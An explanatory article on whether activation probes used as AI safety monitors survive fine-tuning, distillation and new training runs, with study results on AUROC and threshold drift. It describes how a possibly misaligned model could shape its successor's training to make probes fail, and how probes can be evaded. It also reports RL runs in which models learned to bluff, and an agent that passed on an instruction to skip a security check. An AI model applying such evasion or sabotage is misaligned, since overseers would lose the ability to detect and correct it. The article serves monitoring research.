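# Keeping activation probes and other white-box monitors valid when a model is retrained into its successor

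## What is an activation probe, and why is it tied to one set of weights?

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input or behaviour from the numbers the network computes internally while processing that input. Researchers have trained probes on large language models to detect false statements, deceptive answers, harmful requests and deliberately planted backdoors, and developers use some of them as safety monitors. Running a probe adds almost no computation, because the monitored model has already computed the numbers it needs. But a probe is tied to the particular model it was fitted on. Developers often replace a model within months, and AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building the replacement, so the question of whether the old probe still works on the new model comes up repeatedly.

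### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are the activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The length of the vector, d, is the model's width. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies open models with widths of 3,584, 4,096 and 5,120.

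To build a probe, a researcher collects a few hundred inputs with known labels, say harmful and harmless requests, runs the model on them, and records h(x), the residual-stream vector at one chosen layer for input x. The probe itself consists of a weight vector w, as long as h(x), and an offset b. Its score is

s(x) = w·h(x) + b = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w_d h_d(x) + b

Training picks w and b so that the score, squashed to a value between 0 and 1, is as close as possible to 1 for the harmful examples and 0 for the harmless ones. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when s(x) reaches a threshold T. Geometrically, w is a direction in d-dimensional space, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation h(x) lies. Moving h(x) perpendicular to w does not change the score.

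An input has many tokens and the formula takes one vector, so the probe also needs a rule for pooling. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared several rules in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, using requests for information about biological weapons. Averaging over the whole prompt did worst, because the dangerous passage may be a tiny part of a long text. A moving average did better. With this rule, the probe scores each token between 0 and 1, updates a running value to half the new score plus half the old value, and reports the highest value reached. Three consecutive tokens with the top score lift the running value from 0 to 0.875, wherever they occur, but add only 0.003 to a plain average over a thousand tokens. Another variant appends a question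 about whether the input contains harmful biological information and reads the activation at the question's last token.

Besides w, a finished probe includes a layer, a pooling rule, an offset and a threshold. It often also includes a stored mean and standard deviation for every coordinate, which it uses to rescale the activations first. Whoever builds the probe fits or chooses all of these on one model. The choice of layer alone is fairly sensitive to the training data. When Tsatsos used that data to select the layer, the result ranged from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B, depending on which part of the data he held out.

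### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose a probe scores nine prompts. The four harmful ones get 2.1, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.9, 0.2, −0.5, −1.1 and −1.8. With the threshold at T = 0.5, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Together, these rates are the probe's operating point. Raising T to 1.0 removes the false alarm, but the probe then flags only two of the harmful prompts, so the operating point becomes 50% and 0%.

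AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The two highest harmful scores exceed all five harmless ones, 0.6 exceeds four of them and −0.3 exceeds three. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

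AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it gives all false-positive rates equal weight, and a monitor on heavy traffic can only work at very low ones. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its own research and engineering agents in August 2026, and that its online monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A probe with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise around ten million false alarms on the same decisions. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues measure the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale, between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. Most studies of probes on updated models report the ordinary AUROC, which can change little even when performance changes a lot at the strict thresholds a deployed monitor would use.

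### Why w means nothing apart from the weights

In a toy model of width 2, harmless prompts produce activations scattered around (−2, 0) and harmful prompts around (2, 0). A probe fitted to this model has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and its owner sets the threshold T = 1. A typical harmful prompt scores 2 and triggers the alarm, while a typical harmless one scores −2.

If retraining rotates all the model's activations by 30°, the centre of the harmful prompts moves to about (1.73, 1). The old probe reads only the first coordinate, so it scores that centre 1.73, which is lower than before but still high enough to trigger the alarm. After a 90° rotation, the harmful and harmless centres are at (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both score 0, so the probe can't separate the two classes, even though they are as far apart as before. After a 180° rotation, the probe ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones.

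If retraining instead moves every activation by (−3, 0), typical harmful prompts score −1 and typical harmless ones −5. The ranking of prompts is unchanged, and so is AUROC, but the probe no longer flags the typical harmful prompt. A bigger shift of (0, 5) has no effect on the scores because it is perpendicular to w. The distance the activations moved is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on how much of the movement lies along w and whether the classes are still separated in that direction.

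A network's directions can also change without changing its output. A second network could store Rh wherever the first stores h, where R is a rotation, and its later layers could first undo the rotation. The two networks would then produce identical text for every input. The old probe, applied to the second network, would compute w·Rh + b, which is the same as reading the first network along the direction Rᵀw. That direction may represent something unrelated or nothing at all. The second network still contains all the information, but only the vector Rw would recover the old scores, since Rw·Rh = w·h.

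Real retraining changes a model's activations in messier ways than a pure rotation, but often does less harm to a probe. Tsatsos found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors (the models that replaced it), with little loss of AUROC. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a worse result, though for a probe that reads information about the model's context and not for a safety monitor. During reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the performance of a frozen probe, which is left unchanged as the model changes, fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted to each checkpoint's own activations fell only to 0.792, so keeping the old w accounts for 0.078 of the drop. Refitting did not recover the rest, and the experiment does not separate the effects of rotation from loss of information.

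### What a text monitor can and cannot do

A probe is a white-box monitor because it needs access to the model's activations. A black-box monitor, usually another language model, reads only the text a model receives and produces and the actions it takes. Developers can use it on any successor without refitting it, because the meaning of English or Python text does not depend on the internal coordinate system of the network that wrote it. It would give identical verdicts on the two rotated networks in the example. Its error rates may still change if the successor writes in a different style or finds new ways to misbehave.

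Monitoring with a separate model also costs more than using a probe. According to Cunningham and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the inputs of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model, while a linear probe adds around 0.1% (an illustrative figure, as the real architecture is confidential). Their better probes performed between two dedicated classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much as the monitored model. Nobody had yet attacked those probes with knowledge of how they worked, so the comparison holds for ordinary jailbreaks but may not hold for an adversary who targets the probe.

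The reason to probe activations is that they may carry information the text does not. For harmful requests, the evidence is mixed. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that use alarming words in both harmless and harmful senses, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On those prompts, Tsatsos found that probes beat a classifier based only on the prompt's characters by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On a second set of prompts, the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but were benign. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which Tsatsos cites, found that simple word counts detected malicious inputs as well as probes did.

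That result is discouraging for harmful-request probes, but I think it says less about the uses that matter most in a self-improvement loop, where... 

the property a monitor must detect may never reach the text. Whether a request is harmful depends on the words of the request, so a good enough reader of text could in principle always decide it. Whether a model that writes training code intends to sabotage it does not depend on the words in that way. Most published measurements of probes on updated models nevertheless concern harmful requests, on open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, and they carry over to sabotage by frontier research agents only by analogy.

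### How one model helps to build the next

In a self-improvement loop, each model helps train its successor. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into acquiring data, selecting it, updating the parameters and refining outputs, with automated evaluation running alongside. Model n may write training examples for model n+1, grade answers to produce rewards, write the training code, or write the tests used to judge whether model n+1 is good enough. Some of this is already routine. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, researchers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct annotate web pages, trained a classifier on the annotations, and used it to select the pages with enough educational value to keep.

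*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on agents that revise their own instructions. A poisoned benchmark led one agent to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept producing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The agents passed on the flaw through written instructions rather than weights, but the experiment shows why the result of a check on one generation may not hold for the next.

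AI research and development is still far from fully automated. According to Anthropic's own index, published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Raj explains that this means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and that no measured area runs without people. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has an automated "research intern" by its own measurements, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

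### Kinds of change between generations

"Successor" covers anything from a compressed copy to an entirely new network. The table runs from the smallest intervention to the largest.

| Change | What happens to the weights | What happens to the probe's coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Engineers store the same weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16 | Rounding errors |
| Adapter fine-tuning | Training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the originals alone | Some directions move, depending on the training data |
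| Post-training stage | Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning updates the model's own weights | Anything from almost no movement to a clear rotation |
| Distillation | The model trains on a large body of text written by a stronger model | Larger movement, usually with the same width and layers |
| New pretraining run | Training starts again, often with a different architecture | No shared coordinates, and w may have the wrong length |

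This order ranks interventions by size, which need not match how much they damage a probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that quantisation leaves frozen probes largely intact while adapter-style fine-tuning often makes them stale, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) finds the same contrast with small updates that train a model to refuse. Reinforcement learning is hard to place. In the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined, activations had barely moved, with a cosine similarity to the base model's of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction), against 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. Yet reinforcement learning degraded the frozen probe in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. A developer can therefore infer very little about whether a probe still works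 from a label such as "a light round of reinforcement learning".

If the successor comes from a new pretraining run, the old probe may not even produce a score, because a vector of 3,584 numbers cannot multiply an activation of 5,120. Equal widths would not help much, since there is no reason to expect two separate runs to use the same direction for the same thing. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whom Tsatsos cites, built models with hidden triggers and found that a direction for detecting them generalised across different hidden goals within one base model, but not from one base model to another.

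### Three ways for a probe to fail

The most common problem is unintended drift. When developers train the model for a purpose unrelated to the probe, such as better code or longer reasoning, the activations shift and the probe loses accuracy.

Training puts pressure on a probe when developers use its scores to shape the model. They might penalise answers that the probe flags, remove flagged examples from the training data, or discard checkpoints that score badly. Each of these favours weights that produce low scores. A model can score low because it has dropped the bad behaviour, as developers intend, or because it has kept the behaviour but encodes it along directions that w does not measure.

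Deliberate shaping requires an untrusted model, meaning one that might be misaligned and hiding it. If such a model writes data or training code for its successor, it could try to do so in a way that makes the successor's probes fail. It might also influence the labelled examples developers use to refit the probe, and the refitted probe would then have the same problem.

A sabotage probe may stop firing on a new model because the model's internal representations have drifted, because training has taught the model to evade the probe, or because someone has deliberately suppressed its signal. These three failures can look alike from the outside, and they can also look like a model that has stopped misbehaving.

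## How well does an old probe still rank inputs after an update?

Unintended drift is the easiest probe failure to measure because it needs no attacker. A researcher fits a probe to one model, runs the frozen probe on a successor, and compares the AUROC on the same test prompts. The results so far conflict. In one benchmark, routine fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 for nearly half of the frozen probes. In another study, frozen probes performed almost as well after distillation and instruction tuning, which are both much heavier interventions. Neither study tested a probe for sabotage, and the largest model in either has 32 billion parameters.

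### Twelve updates to two models

For *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan trained four kinds of linear probe on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. One detects harmful prompts, another detects personal data such as names and account numbers, and a third separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic text. The fourth, which Duan calls the refusal-compliance monitor, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Each probe reads the last token of a prompt in chat format, at one of six layers between layers 4 and 24. Duan trained five versions of every probe on different subsamples of the data, then froze them.

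The models then went through twelve kinds of update. Five were quantisation methods, and three were LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which Duan trained separately: one on general instructions, one on safety and refusal data, and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, trained the safety adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits. Some quantised versions of Gemma did not exist, which left 2,520 cells, each representing one version of one probe at one layer under one update. Before the full run, Duan set two criteria for damage: a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a final AUROC below 0.70.

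| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

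Merging an adapter made no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the software serves them. A single bad training run doesn't explain it either, since three safety adapters trained from different random seeds gave median changes within 0.024 of each other. Part of the gap between QLoRA and LoRA may come from the training data rather than from training on a quantised model, because QLoRA used only safety data while the LoRA row pools three kinds of data.

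How well an old probe held up depended heavily on the property it monitored. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. These shares include quantisation, where only 16 of 840 cells fell that far, so at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuning cells for personal data (82%) must have done so. Duan suggests that a narrow property, such as the presence of an account number, may occupy low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces, but the benchmark does not test this. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model directly on text with personal data. Training on related text cannot be the whole explanation, though, because safety training left the refusal-compliance probe mostly intact.

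Detection at strict thresholds worsened more than AUROC did. The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by a median of 0.014, but its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 0.117. For harmful prompts, the median drops were 0.024 and 0.100.

Duan then trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The median refitted probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, and a map from the new activations back to the old coordinates also worked. In these cases the updated model still separated the two classes, as the rotated toy model did, but the frozen probe used an outdated direction.

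### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos tested larger changes. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and applied each probe to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. He tested every probe on a type of XSTest prompt left out of its training data and averaged the results over eight such tests. He also trained a new probe on each successor for comparison.

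| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: old probe | Distilled: new probe | Rotation | Chat model: old probe | Chat model: new probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
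| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The worst change against the base model was −0.011 and the best was +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts not used to train the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change. The two smallest rotations, both about 17°, came with changes of +0.027 and +0.006, while the distilled models had rotations of 30° or more and changes between −0.011 and +0.010.

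Some old probes scored higher after the update, but new probes still outperformed the old ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033 AUROC. The successors separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their base models did, which roughly cancelled the old probes' losses. A developer who compared only the AUROC before and after the update would not have noticed that the old probes ranked prompts slightly worse than new ones would.

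The loss could also be larger than the averages. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals are too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training data. With the layer fixed in advance, the Llama probe lost 0.125 after distillation on the group of prompts about historical events.

Tsatsos checked whether the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had moved unusually far by comparing it with 38 control directions. These were built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated the control directions by similar angles, so it seems to rotate directions in these models by about 30° generally.

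### Why a 30° rotation costs so little

A short derivation from signal detection theory, which Tsatsos gives in an appendix, explains why a visibly rotated direction need not ruin a probe. Suppose the probe's scores for harmless and for harmful prompts both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and their means lie d′σ apart. The number d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the separation of the classes in units of their spread. Draw one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. The difference between their scores is also normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ, because the variances of the two scores add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

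AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Now suppose that the activations themselves form two equal, round Gaussian clouds, and that the update turns the line between their centres by an angle θ away from the probe's direction w. Along w, the distance between the centres shrinks by the factor cos θ. The spread stays the same, since a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The old probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

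AUROC after the update = Φ(d′ cos θ/√2)

For a probe with an AUROC of 0.93, the separation d′ is 2.09. A rotation of 30° multiplies d′ by 0.866, which reduces it to 1.81 and the AUROC to about 0.90. The AUROC is 0.89 at 35° and 0.77 at 60°, and it doesn't fall to chance until 90°. The probe tolerates small rotations mostly because the cosine is nearly flat at small angles. AUROC is also compressed near the top of its scale, so losing 13% of the separation lowers it by only 0.03.

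This compression complicates comparisons between probes. By the same formula, a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.85 loses 0.05 after rotating about 36°, but one that starts at 0.99 has to rotate about 50° to lose as much. Duan's personal-data probe started at a median of 0.85 and the refusal-compliance probe at 0.99, so part of the sevenfold difference in their fragility may come from their different starting AUROCs. Duan did not measure how far the directions rotated, so this explanation rests on the formula alone.

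Tsatsos's old probes lost even less than the formula predicts. In the distilled Qwen2.5-32B, which is close to the worked case, the direction had turned by 30.5° and a new probe reached an AUROC of 0.958. The formula predicts 0.93 for the old probe, which scored 0.942. Tsatsos also converted each AUROC into a separation. Across the four distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the new probe's separation, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%.

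A likely reason is that activations spread more in some directions than in others. Suppose two classes have centres 2.09 apart along w, where the spread is 1, and an update keeps this gap but also moves the centres 1.21 apart in a perpendicular direction. The line between the centres has now turned by 30°. If the spread in the new direction is 4, the extra gap is small relative to the spread, and even the best new probe improves the separation only from 2.09 to 2.11. The old probe keeps 99% of that best separation, though the angle would suggest 87%. Tsatsos's results are consistent with some of the rotation lying in directions that don't affect the probe's score, but he calls the pattern exploratory. It rests on four models, and for the chat models the measured share was above the prediction in two cases and below it in the other two.

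### What could reconcile the two results

The two studies nearly agree on one task. Duan's refusal-compliance probe uses XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos trained on, and it was the most stable of Duan's four probes, with a median change of −0.005. Much of the apparent conflict comes from Duan's probes for personal data and for harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, another public dataset, neither of which Tsatsos used. The explanation with the most support is therefore that the studies probed different properties on different datasets. That support is still indirect, because the studies also differ in almost everything else.

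The training differed too. Duan trained small adapters on narrow data, starting from chat models, while Tsatsos took public models that had gone through long and varied post-training, starting from base models. Like Tsatsos's results, other evidence suggests that heavier training does not necessarily do more harm. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, followed frozen probes for harmful prompts through 16 public updates, some of them new post-training stages and some new version releases. AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in their 18 main comparisons, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria, even though many of the alarm thresholds no longer worked. The second half of these comparisons used a different input format from the first, so a switch away from raw text does not by itself seem to break the ranking.

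Adapter training can make an old probe worse at ranking inputs, though how much worse depends on the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained adapters on invented documents, such as news articles and company reports, that describe a model with some hidden habit. They checked whether old truth probes could still tell statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B. When they trained the Qwen adapter on the base model and then added it to the chat model, AUROC fell only to 0.75.

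The probe may be partly right in this case. The documents taught the models to believe in invented companies, and by other measures the Qwen model also came to treat Harry Potter as more likely real than not. A truth probe that scores such statements as true could be reading the model's new belief correctly, but its AUROC would still fall because the researchers compute it from real-world facts. A second stage of training, which taught the model to conceal the habit, raised the AUROC of the directly trained Qwen model back to 0.75, so damage from successive updates does not simply accumulate.

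The prompt position a probe reads may matter as much as the training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, using probes that detect whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Moving a probe to the other version lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth when the probe averaged activations over the text itself. When it read the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, d′ fell by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.93, d′ losses of 0.15, 0.7 and 1.9 would lower the AUROC to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.55.

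This would fit the two studies neatly. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of raw text, whereas Duan read the single last token of a chat-formatted prompt, which normally belongs to the template that introduces the model's reply. Post-training changes how a model replies, so one would expect the activations there to move the most. But the comparison has several weaknesses:

- Laubrock's text probes average many positions and the others read only one, so the effect of position and the effect of pooling cannot be told apart.
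- On the two corpora of longer texts, most text probes were at the highest value the data could register, where a small loss would not show. The informative corpus is a set of short chat messages, on which no model lost more than 0.16.
- Laubrock rescaled each model's activations with that model's own statistics. A truly frozen probe keeps the old statistics and could do worse.

The choice of layer probably explains less. Duan used six fixed layers, including some that nobody would choose for a monitor, while Tsatsos picked the best layer on his training data. But when Tsatsos tried a simpler probe at every layer of every network, the worst loss was 0.030. The way they counted results matters a little more. Duan counted individual cells, so one bad layer or training sample shows up, while Tsatsos averaged over eight tests. Still, Duan's median loss under LoRA, 0.037, exceeds the worst average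 loss in Tsatsos's main results.

None of these studies varies training method, token position or pooling while holding the other two fixed, so their separate effects remain untested. An experiment that needs fairly little compute could test them by running Duan's four probes on Tsatsos's eight successors, once on the last eight tokens of raw text and once on the last token of the chat prompt.

### Checkpoints and post-training stages

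Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and researchers can use them to see when a probe starts to fail. Shire and Kim summarise two unpublished studies that did this. One tested frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. It found that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The other applied probes from one checkpoint to another in OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, and found that the rankings held while the thresholds drifted.

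In an apparent exception, Das and Fioretto applied probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version and found lower accuracy at most layers. But accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so this result does not show that the ranking got worse.

Laubrock's results suggest that post-training can weaken the signal at a given position as well as move it. In four of the six model families, a probe trained and tested on the post-trained version did worse at the last position, on at least one set of texts, than a probe trained and tested on the base model. For Gemma 3 4B, d′ on textbook summaries was 0.90 lower, and no refitted linear probe at that position could have recovered the loss. The information was still available at the positions of the text, so a developer whose refitted probe fails could try reading the model at other positions.

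The evidence from pretraining concerns different properties and different probes. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to predict whether it would solve a given problem in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Their best probe was a small neural network that reads every layer. When trained on the OLMo-3 7B checkpoint at step 200,000, it scored an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one. On Apertus-8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.74 on the final checkpoint, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on the final checkpoint. A second design, which adds trained adapter weights to the model, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 between the same two OLMo-3 checkpoints.

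Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between activations and success is an invariant property of the architecture. Two training runs are too little evidence for that claim, and the result may not carry over to the linear probes that safety monitors use. A linear probe reached only 0.58 on their task to begin with, so its performance had little room to fall.

They also damaged one checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. With the stronger noise, the model's average score on the problems fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, so it still ranked problems by how likely the model was to solve them almost as well as before. But it predicted an average score of 0.46, which was far too high.

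An early checkpoint may also lack the signal. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* trains a new probe at each checkpoint of the Pythia models to identify which of several items in the prompt goes with a given name. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose steadily throughout pretraining, while in the two smallest models it stayed close to that of guessing among the items. A weak result from an early or small model is therefore poor evidence of whether a later, larger one would support the same probe.

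### Reinforcement learning

The reported effects of reinforcement learning on old probes range from no damage to a reversed ranking. Tsatsos examined reinforcement-learning checkpoints whose activations had barely changed and found that AUROC changed by at most 0.002. He left these checkpoints out of his main results because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives an update.

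*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a harder test. It studies when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, teaches a model to bluff. The probe predicts whether the answer to a problem can be derived. On the easier of two settings, it was 99% accurate before training. In the ten runs there that collapsed, the frozen probe still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, and in six collapsed runs on the harder setting it had 0.895 to 0.953. But the scores had shifted so far that even underivable problems had a positive average score, which counts as derivable under the probe's original cutoff.

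Other results are worse. In the coding run described earlier, from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting recovered only about half of the frozen probe's lost accuracy. Accuracy here is how often the probe names the right item, so it cannot be compared with an AUROC. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which deception probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, even though the training never used the probes' scores. An average below 0.5 means that the probes tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. But results varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 0.261. The tests also came from domains outside the probes' training data, so some of the failure may be unrelated to the update.

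Probes for a property of the input, such as whether a problem has a derivable answer, may survive reinforcement learning better than probes for the model's own conduct. That would be a problem for a self-improvement loop, because a sabotage probe tracks the model's conduct. Three or four studies with different models, tasks and measures are too few to establish this pattern.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* also gives a reason for caution about refitted probes, which most of these studies treat as the standard for what a model still represents. It compares a frozen probe with one refitted for a changed prompt, leaving the model unchanged. Both probes were perfect on held-out examples in which the model followed its instructions. On trials designed to separate truth from rival explanations, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. The training examples had not determined which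 property the probe would learn. If the same can happen after an update, a refitted probe with a high AUROC on familiar test data may not detect what the old one did.

### A new pretraining run

The direct evidence on models with separate pretraining goes back to April 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Sleeper agents are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to do harm. To find a direction that reveals the trigger, the researchers subtracted the model's mean activation on one prompt from its mean activation on a contrasting one. Tsatsos reports that a direction found this way also worked on other sleeper agents built from the same base model, whatever their hidden goals, but not on those built from a different base model.

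Much of the later work agreed with the positive half of that result. Models fine-tuned from one base start with the same coordinates, and fine-tuning often preserves enough of them for an old direction to work. In 2025, Shrivastava and Holtzman found that linear probes trained on base models often transferred to the instruction-tuned versions, and Tsatsos extended this to distillation. However, the sleeper agents had a common base and different goals, and none was the successor of another.

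The negative half matters most to a developer who pretrains a new model from scratch. It is a single result on models with artificial triggers, but one would expect it when training runs share no coordinates. The good results for frozen probes in 2026 all come from successors that inherited their predecessor's weights, so they give no reason to expect an unmodified probe to rank prompts better than chance on a successor trained from scratch.

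## Why can the alarm threshold fail while the ranking survives?

An update that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking of prompts, so AUROC stays the same. But it can cause many more harmless prompts to reach the threshold T and trigger an alarm.

### Shifted and stretched scores

Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer who accepts false alarms on 1% of these prompts sets the threshold T at 2.33, because 1% of their scores lie above that value. The scores of harmful prompts have the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. The table shows what happens at the old threshold after three changes that keep the prompts in the same order.

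| Change to every score | False alarms | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Add 1 | 9% | 88% | 0.96 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 2.6% | 71% | 0.96 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 20% | 0.96 |

After the upward shift, T is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new benign mean, and 9% of a normal distribution lies above it. After the stretch, T is 2.33/1.2 = 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.6% lies above it.

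An upward shift in scores of only about 0.27 standard deviations doubles the false-alarm rate if the target was 1%. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the false-alarm rate by about 5 if the target was 5%, by 9 if it was 1%, and by 18 if it was 0.1%. Monitors on heavy traffic are therefore especially exposed, because they need strict thresholds to keep the number of false alarms manageable.

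### Sixteen public updates at a 1% target

Shire and Kim measured how much their 16 public updates changed the false-alarm rate. On each older model, they set T so that at most 1% of a stored set of benign prompts reached it, and they kept that T for the successor. They repeated the measurement for two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total. Because the result depends on which benign prompts are used to set T, they averaged over 1,000 random splits.

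A monitor fails closed, in their terms, if the update at least doubles its false-positive rate, so that it blocks work it used to let through. It fails open if the update at least halves that rate, which makes it more permissive than its owner intended. The table shows eight of the 18 comparisons. The last column averages the ratio over all the splits, so it can differ a little from the ratio of the average rates.

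| Update | AUROC | Harmful prompts detected | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 0.917 → 0.911 | 40% → 79% | 17.4 (fails closed) |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 0.920 → 0.921 | 41% → 68% | 6.8 (fails closed) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 0.909 → 0.913 | 37% → 43% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 0.916 → 0.916 | 42% → 57% | 3.2 (fails closed) |
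| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised stage | 0.973 → 0.976 | 71% → 90% | 5.9 (fails closed) |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference stage | 0.986 → 0.986 | 83% → 84% | 1.05 |
| Tulu-3-8B, supervised to preference stage | 0.987 → 0.986 | 83% → 78% | 0.78 |
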